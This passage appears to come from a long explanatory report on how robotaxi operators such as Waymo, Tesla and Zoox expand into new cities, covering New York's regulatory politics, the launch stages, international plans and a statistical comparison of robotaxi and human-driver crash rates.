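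Waymo has since tried to build support. In September 2026 a group called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for robotaxis in New York with Waymo's money and advice. Its board includes Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the City Council, and Mark Schroeder, who used to run the state's motor vehicle department. Schroeder told Jefferson that part of his role would be to talk with the unions. Hochul won re-election in November (Colon, 2026, *Election Recap*). She could put a new proposal in her next budget, in January 2027, without facing voters again that year.

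### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla put cars on New York's streets without a permit while Waymo was waiting for a new one. In late August and early September 2026, journalists at the news site Gothamist saw several of Tesla's Cybercabs in Manhattan. In Texas and Florida the Cybercab is a driverless taxi without a steering wheel, but the ones in New York each had a steering wheel with a person behind it, and they carried no paying passengers.

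New York City's transportation department said Tesla was testing a Level 2 system. A human is still the driver at that level, so Tesla didn't need an autonomous vehicle permit. City officials learned about the cars when they saw them on the road, and then contacted the company, according to Khalifeh's *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (2026).

As a result, Waymo needs two permits to test its system with a trained human behind the wheel, even though the system can do all the driving, while Tesla needs no permit for a system that requires constant human attention. The law treats a supervised car as an ordinary car with advanced cruise control, which makes sense if the human is really watching. But people who supervise a system that rarely makes mistakes tend to stop paying attention. Training therefore matters for the drivers of both cars, but the city can't use permit conditions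 to require it of Tesla.

Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst, speculated to Khalifeh that Tesla might be trying to build a group of supporters large enough to overwhelm regulators, as Uber did in the 2010s. Tesla had advertised jobs for "AI safety operators" in Queens and Buffalo but had not announced a New York service. Even after running supervised cars, Tesla would face the same state and city rules as Waymo if it removed the human.

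### Is New York closed only because of politics?

In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) wrote that the reason the city has no driverless taxis "is not technical, it is political." Popa is right that the law keeps them out today. Even a perfect robotaxi could not legally carry a passenger in Manhattan without a human driver.

The law stayed in place for political reasons. Hochul withdrew her proposal because it lacked support in the legislature, and neither she nor the city said that Waymo's tests had gone badly. Because her plan excluded New York City, its defeat kept robotaxis out of places like Buffalo but made no difference in the city.

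But the claim also implies that Waymo's cars would work in New York if the law allowed them, and the tests don't establish that, because "thousands" of miles is very little driving. Suppose the cars drove 10,000 miles without a crash. If the chance of a crash in any mile is *p*, the chance of none in 10,000 miles is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent as long as *p* is below about 3 in 10,000. Driving 10,000 miles without a crash would therefore be consistent with an average of one crash every 3,300 miles or so, which is far worse than an ordinary driver's record.

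Short tests can show other things, such as how often a safety driver has to take over and whether the cars get stuck behind double-parked trucks. The numbers of reports and meetings that Waymo cites don't show either of these. The tests also didn't include picking up passengers, which in Midtown often means stopping where there is no legal space. Waymo has driven far more in San Francisco, but Manhattan is much more crowded.

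Winter is another unknown. Waymo's California ODD rules out driverless operation in widespread snow or ice, and New York typically gets more than two feet of snow a year. The test permit ran through an entire winter, so Waymo may have learned a good deal about winter conditions there. This limit would not keep the service out of New York, since Waymo opened in Denver, which gets about twice as much snow. But a New York service with the same limit would have to close after heavy snowfalls.

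The political objections vary, and the one about jobs has the most organized support. TLC Commissioner Midori Valdivia said the commission was concerned for the livelihoods of 180,000 drivers. *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has said he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when deciding on rules. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called autonomous vehicles "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all."

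The drivers have a strong case. They would bear most of the losses from a change that would benefit passengers and a company in California, and many of them already lost income when Uber arrived. A fee like the one in Hochul's plan would compensate them little, since $1 million split among 180,000 drivers is less than $6 each. But their case supports compensation or a slow introduction at least as much as a ban. It also doesn't depend on how well the cars drive, because better software would resolve the safety objection while increasing the threat to jobs.

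The safety evidence has moved in Waymo's favor. In July 2026 a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The corrected version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). However, it compared Waymo's cars in other cities with for-hire vehicles in New York, so some of the difference may come from differences in the streets.

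Skeptics can object that crash rates leave out blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses. A Johns Hopkins analysis cited by Jefferson found the industry's safety data limited and inconsistent. These objections are reasons for more testing with published results, which New York can't get while no company has a permit.

Schwartz now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers, but he worries more about how many there will be. He told Nessen that Waymo was "behaving very well right now" but asked whether that would last once ten companies were competing in New York. The city has reason to worry, because it failed to limit Uber in 2015 and the number of Uber cars later passed 80,000. A robotaxi that replaces a taxi adds little traffic, but one that replaces a subway trip adds a car to the street, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. Congestion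 is a better reason to limit robotaxis than to ban them, because the city could cap their number, much as it limited ride-hailing cars in 2018 by no longer issuing most new licenses.

Supporters can argue that a ban would also prevent some benefits. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York told Streetsblog, a site that covers street safety, that human drivers sometimes refuse blind passengers with service dogs. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse them. And if the lower rate of serious crashes carried over to New York even in part, each year of delay would result in some injuries or deaths that robotaxis would have prevented.

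Politics is enough to explain why New York has no robotaxis, but nobody yet knows how well they would work there. The city could find out without committing to a service by renewing Waymo's permit for more cars, keeping the safety drivers, and requiring the company to publish a record of every takeover and every blocked lane. Drivers' groups would have reason to resist even a trial, since good results would weaken the case for keeping the law as it is.

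### Boston and Washington

Boston and Washington have had similar arguments. Massachusetts has no law that permits a driverless taxi service, and its testing rules require a human in the car. In 2025 Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle and a study of the effects on jobs before any service could begin. Even if the law changed, Boston's narrow, irregular streets and snowy winters would make driving harder to automate there than in most of Waymo's current cities.

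Washington came closer to allowing driverless rides, but a council bill on deploying autonomous vehicles failed in committee in November 2026 amid disputes over job losses and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Waymo had already been preparing to carry passengers in the city. As in New York, it can improve its software for Washington's streets, but it can't offer driverless rides there until the law changes.

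## How operators open new cities

Even where the law allows driverless taxis, operators have to gather their own evidence that a car can handle a particular city. In its newer cities, Waymo runs its cars without a human before the public can ride, whereas Tesla carried paying passengers in Austin for months with an employee in the car.

### Before the first driverless trip

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes three stages of driving in a new place. Employees first drive the cars by hand. The system then drives with a safety driver behind the wheel. Once Waymo has judged the system ready, it drives with nobody in the driver's seat.

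During manual driving, the cars record each street with their cameras and lidar, and Waymo turns the recordings into a map. Several passes along a street help separate permanent features from temporary ones, such as a parked van. In the second stage, the safety driver takes over whenever the car seems about to make a mistake. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened without the takeover, and they find that some takeovers prevented a crash and others were unnecessary.

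Waymo also measures its cars' performance in a new city against "a proven baseline" to find local peculiarities, according to *Safe, Routine, Ready*, its November 2025 announcement of driverless operation in five more cities. If necessary, engineers adjust the software, test it on the road and in simulation, and include the change in a regular release. Waymo writes that these peculiarities "are becoming fewer with every city", but it gives no figures and doesn't specify the baseline.

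Suppose the software brakes hard once every 10,000 miles in established cities, and 50 test cars each drive 120 miles a day in a new one. They would cover 300,000 miles in 50 days, so engineers would expect about 30 hard stops if the new city were no harder for the car. Chance alone typically moves that number by five or six (the square root of 30), so a count of 45 would very probably mean the new city is harder. Engineers could then look at where the extra stops happened. A problem that comes up once in a million miles would probably not appear at all.

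Operators use simulation to test some of the rarer situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a large set of scenarios in which another road user does something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of the car. Waymo draws them from human crash data, its own test driving and experts' knowledge of the ODD. It runs a proposed software version through every scenario, records collisions and the risk of serious injury, and adds up the results. The passing standard is based on a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Waymo also lists how the new ODD differs from earlier ones and which scenarios it reused or created.

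These scenarios test how the car responds to danger that other people cause. Many of Waymo's worst problems in 2026 began with the car's own decisions, such as driving into floodwater or a closed freeway lane. A car could avoid every simulated collision and still make those decisions. Waymo tests ordinary driving in other ways, but those tests evidently missed these problems too.

A formal safety review precedes driverless operation. Afterwards, Waymo monitors whether the cars still meet the measures on which it based its approval.

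### From employees to the public

The first passengers in driverless cars are the operator's employees. On July 8, 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless rides for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Employees can report problems that a driving test may miss, such as a car that waits at the wrong entrance of a hospital or a support line that nobody answers.

Operators next invite members of the public. When Waymo opened its service to the first public riders in four cities in February 2026, it said it would invite more on a rolling basis "to ensure a seamless experience", according to Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities*. This stage mostly tests the business, since an operator that admits everyone on the first day may have too few cars, chargers or support staff. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its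 waiting list before it opened to everyone on August 4.

The first service area is usually small. Waymo says it draws the area around "the places you actually need to go" (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*), so demand matters as well as how hard the streets are to drive.

Waymo repeats similar steps when it adds airports or freeways. In August it described driverless testing on Dallas freeways as "the final step" before offering freeway rides to the public. In the Bay Area, only selected riders could use freeways at first, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo added airport rides in Las Vegas in October 2026, about a month after its service opened there, although the service area was only 24 square miles.

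On October 27, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five metropolitan areas within a week. According to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), Los Angeles gained the coast as far as Torrance, Nashville gained southern districts, and the eastern part of Orlando's service area nearly doubled. San Diego's area expanded north to La Jolla, growing from 50 to about 90 square miles according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). The Bay Area's expanded south to include the Berryessa train station in San José.

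The areas in Herger's September table total about 1,600 square miles, so this was an increase of roughly 15 percent. All of it was in places where Waymo already had depots, staff and some local driving experience.

### How the timetable has shrunk

The table gives the main dates for 13 cities. It leaves out early visits that did not lead directly to a service, such as Google's tests in San Francisco from 2009.

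| City | Main testing began | First driverless trips | Opening to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | October 2017 | Everyone, October 2020 |
| San Francisco | 2021 | March 2022 | Everyone, June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | Early 2023 | Everyone, November 2024 |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2024 | Everyone, March 2025 |
| Atlanta | 2024 | Early 2025 | Everyone, June 2025 |
| Miami | 2025 | November 2025 | Invited riders, January 2026 |
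| Dallas | 2025 | Late 2025 | Invited riders, February 2026; everyone, August 2026 |
| San Antonio | 2025 | Late 2025 | Invited riders, February 2026; everyone, October 2026 |
| Houston and Orlando | 2025 | Late 2025 | Invited riders, February 2026 |
| San Diego and Tampa | 2025 | Summer 2026 | Invited riders, September 2026; everyone, October 2026 |
| Denver | 2025 | Summer 2026 | Invited riders, September 2026 |

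In Phoenix, 36 months passed between the first driverless trip and a service open to everyone. The wait was 27 months in San Francisco, about 21 in Los Angeles and 12 in Austin. In San Diego and Tampa, it was at most 14 weeks, from July 8 to October 14. The decline was uneven, with waits of about eight months in Dallas and about ten in San Antonio, where floods interrupted service in the spring.

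The comparison favors the newer cities, because Waymo was still inventing much of its technology in Phoenix, and California's permits slowed San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo has also favored warm cities with wide roads. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* (Levin, 2025) included Detroit and Washington in the company's plans for 2026. Waymo easily passed 12 cities, but neither Detroit nor Washington had opened by the start of December. The timetable might look less impressive if Waymo had started with the hardest cities on its list.

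A shorter wait also leaves less time to encounter rare events. If a city has one serious flood a year on average, and floods come at random, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*). That is 95 percent over Phoenix's three years but 15 percent over two months. In San Antonio, a flood swept a Waymo car into a creek about two months after the first invited riders began using the service. Service in Tampa opened to the public midway through hurricane season, after less than a year of testing.

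Experience in other cities can fill some of this gap, because what Waymo learns about floods in San Antonio should also help in Tampa. That works only if Waymo learns it before opening the next city, but its flood recall still had no final remedy when the company invited riders in several of these cities.

Waymo's announcements don't always make clear whether a city is open to everyone or only to invited riders. In July it referred to "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and ride. Quartz (2026) listed 11 existing cities at the time, but two of them, Dallas and San Antonio, still required an invitation. In late October, Waymo was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas, and Denver was not among the cities it had opened to everyone that month. If those were the only exceptions, 13 cities were fully open, which would explain why Aguilar Prieto reported 13 operating areas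 in November.

### Waymo in Austin

Austin was a natural choice for Waymo's fourth city. Google had tested there in 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through an Austin neighborhood in a prototype with no steering wheel. Texas law already allowed driverless cars when Waymo returned. Snow is rare, and the city's downtown, university and nightlife produce many short trips. But Austin has hills in the west, fast frontage roads beside its freeways and large festival crowds.

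Waymo resumed testing in Austin in 2023 and began driverless trips for employees there in March 2024. That September, it agreed to offer its Austin and Atlanta rides through Uber. Waymo supplies the cars and is responsible for the driving, while Uber finds the passengers and manages much of the fleet's cleaning, charging and repair.

Waymo's partnership with Uber suits a service with a small ODD. If someone wants to go beyond Waymo's area, or if a storm stops the robotaxis, Uber can send a human driver. In a city where Waymo uses only its own app, the passenger has to find another service. Uber also gave Waymo access to many customers from the first day.

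The disadvantage is that passengers can't count on getting a Waymo car. For this reason, Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, called the experience a "crapshoot", according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Waymo will offer rides in both cities through its own app from January 2028, when Uber's exclusive rights end (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*).

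Waymo's Austin service opened in March 2025, covering 37 square miles. It grew to 90 that July and to about 150 by September 2026, about four times the original area. Waymo added freeway rides in 2026 and suspended them in November. The October expansion didn't include Austin.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of driving software, presents Austin as an example of Waymo's general method. Waymo began with a bounded area and widened it as data confirmed that the cars performed well in local traffic. But the cars' repeated failures to stop for school buses became known only after the service opened, partly because a later software update introduced a new fault. Careful preparation for a city doesn't guarantee that the next version of the software will perform as well there.

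### The dispute over method

BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch* reports that Waymo believes driverless cars need several kinds of sensor to be safe on a large scale. Waymo also holds that a car's good driving in one place is only partial evidence that it will drive well in another, so an operator should map and test each area before removing the human driver.

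Tesla's approach is based on the fact that people can drive on unfamiliar roads by sight. It trains its software on recordings from a very large number of customers' cars in many places. If the software learns to drive in general, Tesla shouldn't need a detailed map of every city or expensive sensors on every car. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors can reduce safety, because the software must choose which readings to use when they conflict.

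Musk identifies a real engineering problem, but disagreement between sensors is also useful information. If lidar detects an object that the cameras miss, the car can slow down until it has more data, while a car with only cameras gets no such warning. But camera-only cars are cheaper, so an operator can buy more of them for the same money, which could reduce fares and waiting times.

Maps may matter less to the cost of opening a new city than the dispute suggests. Suppose a 150-square-mile area has 3,000 miles of road, and ten cars between them drive each road five times. At 100 miles a day per car, they finish in 15 days. Waymo then has to process the recordings and keep the map up to date, but a few weeks of mapping can't explain why launches take a year. Most of the time goes into checking how well the car drives, preparing depots and obtaining permits.

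General software still needs those checks. Even if Tesla's system drives equally well everywhere, Tesla can establish this only by testing it in different places. Tesla has also restricted its cars to limited areas and put employees in them. The practical disagreement is about how much evidence an operator needs before it removes the employee and expands the area.

### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small fleet of Model Y cars, a limited group of riders and an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. By spring 2026, the service area had grown from about 20 to 245 square miles, according to Electrek, but Tesla had only about 44 autonomous vehicles there.

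Early in 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers without an employee in the car. In May, Electrek reported that most Tesla rides still included a safety driver. The company had opened only two of the seven new cities it had promised for the first half of the year.

Driverless operation then grew quickly. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without supervision in late July and more than one million on September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The same day, it introduced the Cybercab to passengers in Austin. The car has two seats, no steering wheel or pedals, and a button that makes it pull over when that is safe (Xinhua, 2026, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*). Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas at the time, including 45 Cybercabs. NHTSA said it was in contact with the company and evaluating the situation.

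If its software turns out to be weaker than expected, Tesla can put a safety driver in a Model Y but not in the Cybercab in Austin, because nobody inside the Cybercab can steer it. Putting passengers in the Cybercab therefore committed Tesla to driverless operation in a way that its earlier service had not.

By October, Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs in service in Austin. Its service area there grew from about 272 square miles earlier in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 in early December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), which takes the figures from an independent tracking site. The last expansion added 247 square miles, almost exactly as much as Waymo added across five metropolitan areas in October.

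Tesla opened in San Antonio in November with an advertised service area of 274 square miles, compared with Waymo's 59, but enthusiasts found that they couldn't book rides in some parts of Tesla's map. Passengers in Texas have often been able to book in only part of the advertised area, according to *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026).

A large area also needs many cars. If *ρ* available cars per square mile are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√*ρ*) miles. The table below applies this formula to recent fleet figures, assuming every car is available. Waymo's figures come from Herger's September count, and Tesla's Houston fleet figure comes from Lambert (2026), *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*.

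| Service | Cars | Square miles | Distance to nearest car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Austin | 300 | 150 | 0.35 miles |
| Tesla, Austin | 300 Cybercabs | 689 | 0.76 miles |
| Waymo, Houston | 50 | 50 | 0.5 miles |
| Tesla, Houston | 34 | about 250 | 1.36 miles |

Real distances are longer because many cars are occupied and cars can't drive to riders in a straight line. If three-quarters of a fleet is busy, the distance doubles. Tesla also has Model Y cars in Austin that the table leaves out. Still, the calculation helps explain why Electrek found in May that Tesla's passengers waited more than 15 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 minutes for Waymo's. Tesla's rides were cheaper, at about $0.81 a mile against Waymo's $1.36 to $1.43.

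### What the results show so far

Waymo added ten cities in the year after November 2025 and Tesla added six, although Tesla should have been faster if general software made new cities easy. In November 2025, Levin counted five cities for Waymo and two markets for Tesla, which had safety monitors in its cars in both. A year later Waymo had 15 cities and San Antonio was Tesla's eighth, so Tesla grew faster in proportion. Waymo's public rides were driverless in all 15 cities, but Tesla's Bay Area service still had a human in the driver's seat.

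Tesla has a better case on how fast it expands within a city. Its Austin service area grew from 20 to 689 square miles in under 18 months, and the fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day in early December, nearly three times as much as six weeks earlier. Judging by Hubbard's data, Waymo drove about 350,000 miles a day in California alone in the third quarter, so Tesla's daily mileage is no longer negligible compared with Waymo's.

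The quality of that driving is much harder to judge. On December 2, Tesla said its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. It was unclear whether this included supervised driving or tests before the service opened, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A mile with an attentive employee aboard is weaker evidence of good driving than a driverless mile, because the employee may have prevented a crash. Waymo had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June.

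*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes Tesla's early performance in Austin as strong, especially at complicated intersections. But the fleet was still small and had staff aboard, so that performance helps little in judging the Cybercab. Tesla has shown that cars relying mainly on cameras can carry passengers without a human aboard to supervise across several hundred square miles. It hasn't yet shown that they do so as safely as Waymo's cars, or that a new city requires no local preparation.

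Waymo's results also leave the argument about sensors unsettled. Its cars had lidar and radar when they drove into floods and construction zones, and the car in San Antonio had detected the water. Tesla's emphasis on better general software may therefore prove useful even if its choice of sensors is wrong.

### Zoox

Zoox uses several kinds of sensor, as Waymo does, but its vehicle has no place for a driver, like the Cybercab. It can't use that vehicle for the safety-driver stage in the usual way, so it first maps and tests in converted Toyota SUVs with employees at the wheel. It then has to check that software developed partly in the SUVs works in its own vehicle, which has different dimensions and brakes.

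Amazon's Zoox opened a limited service in Las Vegas in September 2025, according to *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway*. At first the cars took passengers only between a few chosen destinations on and near the Strip. With fixed stops, the cars don't have to find a safe place to pull over at an arbitrary address, which is one of the harder parts of a taxi ride, but passengers may have to walk from the nearest stop. Amazon has announced a plant near Silicon Valley that could build as many as 10,000 vehicles a year, but a factory does little to shorten the testing that each new city needs.

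### China and the Gulf

Chinese operators also began with small areas. Baidu started charging for driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022, in a development zone of about 13 square kilometers (5 square miles) and only during the day. By 2024 its service in the city covered more than 3,000 square kilometers (1,160 square miles). Baidu extended the hours and area as it gained experience and permits.

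Pony.ai followed a similar path in Beijing and Guangzhou, where it began in outlying districts with newer and wider roads. Local governments in China often designate test zones and decide when an operator may remove the safety driver. They can also send information from traffic lights directly to cars, which then rely less on cameras to recognize the color of a distant signal. An operator that comes to depend on this information will have to do without it in cities that don't provide it.

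WeRide opened a service in Abu Dhabi with Uber in December 2024, with an employee in each car, and began commercial driverless rides there in November 2025. Baidu and Pony.ai have also made agreements to operate in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi and Dubai are more like Phoenix than central London, with wide, well-maintained roads, little rain, and traffic that keeps to the right as it does in mainland China.

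Summer temperatures above 45 degrees Celsius (113 degrees Fahrenheit) strain computers and batteries, and dust collects on sensors. Road signs are in Arabic and English, and large roundabouts are common. Rain is rare, but a storm can overwhelm roads with little drainage, as record floods showed in April 2024. An operator may run normal service for years before encountering such conditions.

### London and Tokyo

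Waymo's plans for London and Tokyo require a bigger change, because traffic in Britain and Japan keeps to the left. The sensors work the same way on either side, but much of the driving behavior has to be reversed. Right turns cross oncoming traffic, cars go clockwise around roundabouts, and passengers normally get out on the left. Software that predicts that turning cars will come from the same direction as in America may check the wrong place for hazards.

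Engineers can make some practice material for left-hand traffic by mirroring recordings of American streets. The mirrored recordings have the right geometry, but the writing on signs is backward. A mirrored street in Phoenix still has American road markings, wide lanes and American drivers, so engineers also need recordings from the new country to learn how people behave there.

In London, Waymo can write some of the changes directly into its software as rules. British traffic lights show red and amber together before green, and drivers may not turn on red as they often can in the United States. Cars generally shouldn't enter the yellow grids at junctions unless their exit is clear. Other differences are less exact. Pedestrians may legally cross most streets wherever they like, and on a street narrowed by parked cars, a flash of the headlights often means "you go first", although officially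 it only warns that the other driver is there.

Tokyo's signs, traffic rules and streets pose their own difficulties. Stop signs are red triangles that point downward, and traffic lights are often horizontal. A green arrow shown with a red light allows cars to go only in the direction of the arrow. Drivers must stop before most railway crossings even when no train is coming. Many back streets have no sidewalk, so pedestrians and cyclists share the road with cars. A planner tuned to leave the wide gaps common in Phoenix might hardly move on these streets.

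Waymo began in Tokyo in April 2025 by having human drivers from Nihon Kotsu, a local taxi company, collect data in seven central districts. According to The Robot Report, the cars were there to adapt the system to local traffic patterns and road features. It also reports that Waymo planned to carry passengers in London in 2026, but at the end of October its service map still showed only the 15 American cities.

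Waymo has since added Madrid and Toronto to its plans, two cities where people drive on the right. Even so, it does not expect to carry passengers in Toronto until 2028, about two years after announcing the service. In Tampa, it took less than ten months to go from the announcement to the first public riders. Toronto's winters, Canadian law and the need to build a local operation from scratch may all contribute to the longer schedule.

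## Crash records and whether they carry over to a new city

People in Toronto or New York can judge Waymo's cars only by how they drive elsewhere. Waymo's published crash record covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Potter quoted both percentages in November when reporting California's freeway ban. But the comparison covers only ordinary streets, and the miles come from five of Waymo's 15 cities.

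### Results by city and type of crash

The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and about 1,024. The Waymo counts include every such crash, whoever caused it. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
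|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's highest rate, in Los Angeles, is 1.7 times its lowest, in Austin, while the human benchmark for San Francisco is 3.4 times the one for Phoenix. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the human benchmark is far higher there, so the 90 percent reduction in San Francisco doesn't mean that Waymo's cars drive best in that city.

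Some of the percentages come from very few events. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

The reduction also varies by crash type. The next table compares the number of injury crashes the benchmark predicts with the number Waymo had, leaving out a few smaller categories.

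| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

A robotaxi can avoid running red lights or drifting off the road, but it can do less about a driver who hits it from behind. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers.

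*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the same pattern by comparing the mix of crash types, a method that works even for companies that don't publish their mileage. If one type falls by more than crashes as a whole, its share of the total shrinks. In Waymo's figures, the intersection share of injury crashes falls from 39 percent to 8 percent. The mix the paper finds agrees with the earlier studies of crash rates, but the method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

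### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports to NHTSA, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under the original rules, even a scrape in a parking lot could count, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Waymo's researchers addressed this mismatch in several papers. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks for human crash rates, Chen and colleagues (2024) matched them to the streets where Waymo drives, and Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving.

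The benchmark uses police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the total. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

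The researchers then correct for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if some of those also go unreported, its figures for them understate the reduction.

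Finally, the researchers divide each area into small cells and give more weight to the cells where Waymo drives most. If *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate in cell *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, then:

benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20 percent of their driving downtown, they average 2.8 citywide. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2). If the fleet has 1.2 crashes per million miles, it is 75 percent below that benchmark but only 57 percent below the citywide average.

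The method can't adjust for how much people drive at night, when crashes are more frequent, because the mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, did its own comparison of robotaxi and human crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's mileage but made their own judgments about the crashes. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

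The researchers started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that happened when the automation wasn't driving, or that weren't really crashes, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

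Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

| City | Waymo, all crashes | Human, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Human, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
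| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |

Austin is the only city where Waymo had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers, but that rate is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so little data, the true rate could be from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo's overall crash rate there was only 35 percent lower than human drivers'. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the table supports that explanation. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in San Francisco, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles, which has the same legal threshold for reporting damage. San Francisco's dense traffic should produce plenty of minor crashes, so many of them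 probably never appear in police reports. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower.

Across all four cities, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. But both of the rates they compared were much lower than in Waymo's analysis, at 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. The injury benchmarks again differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is more than five times theirs. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo gave extra weight to dense streets, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco is therefore less certain than its overall result.

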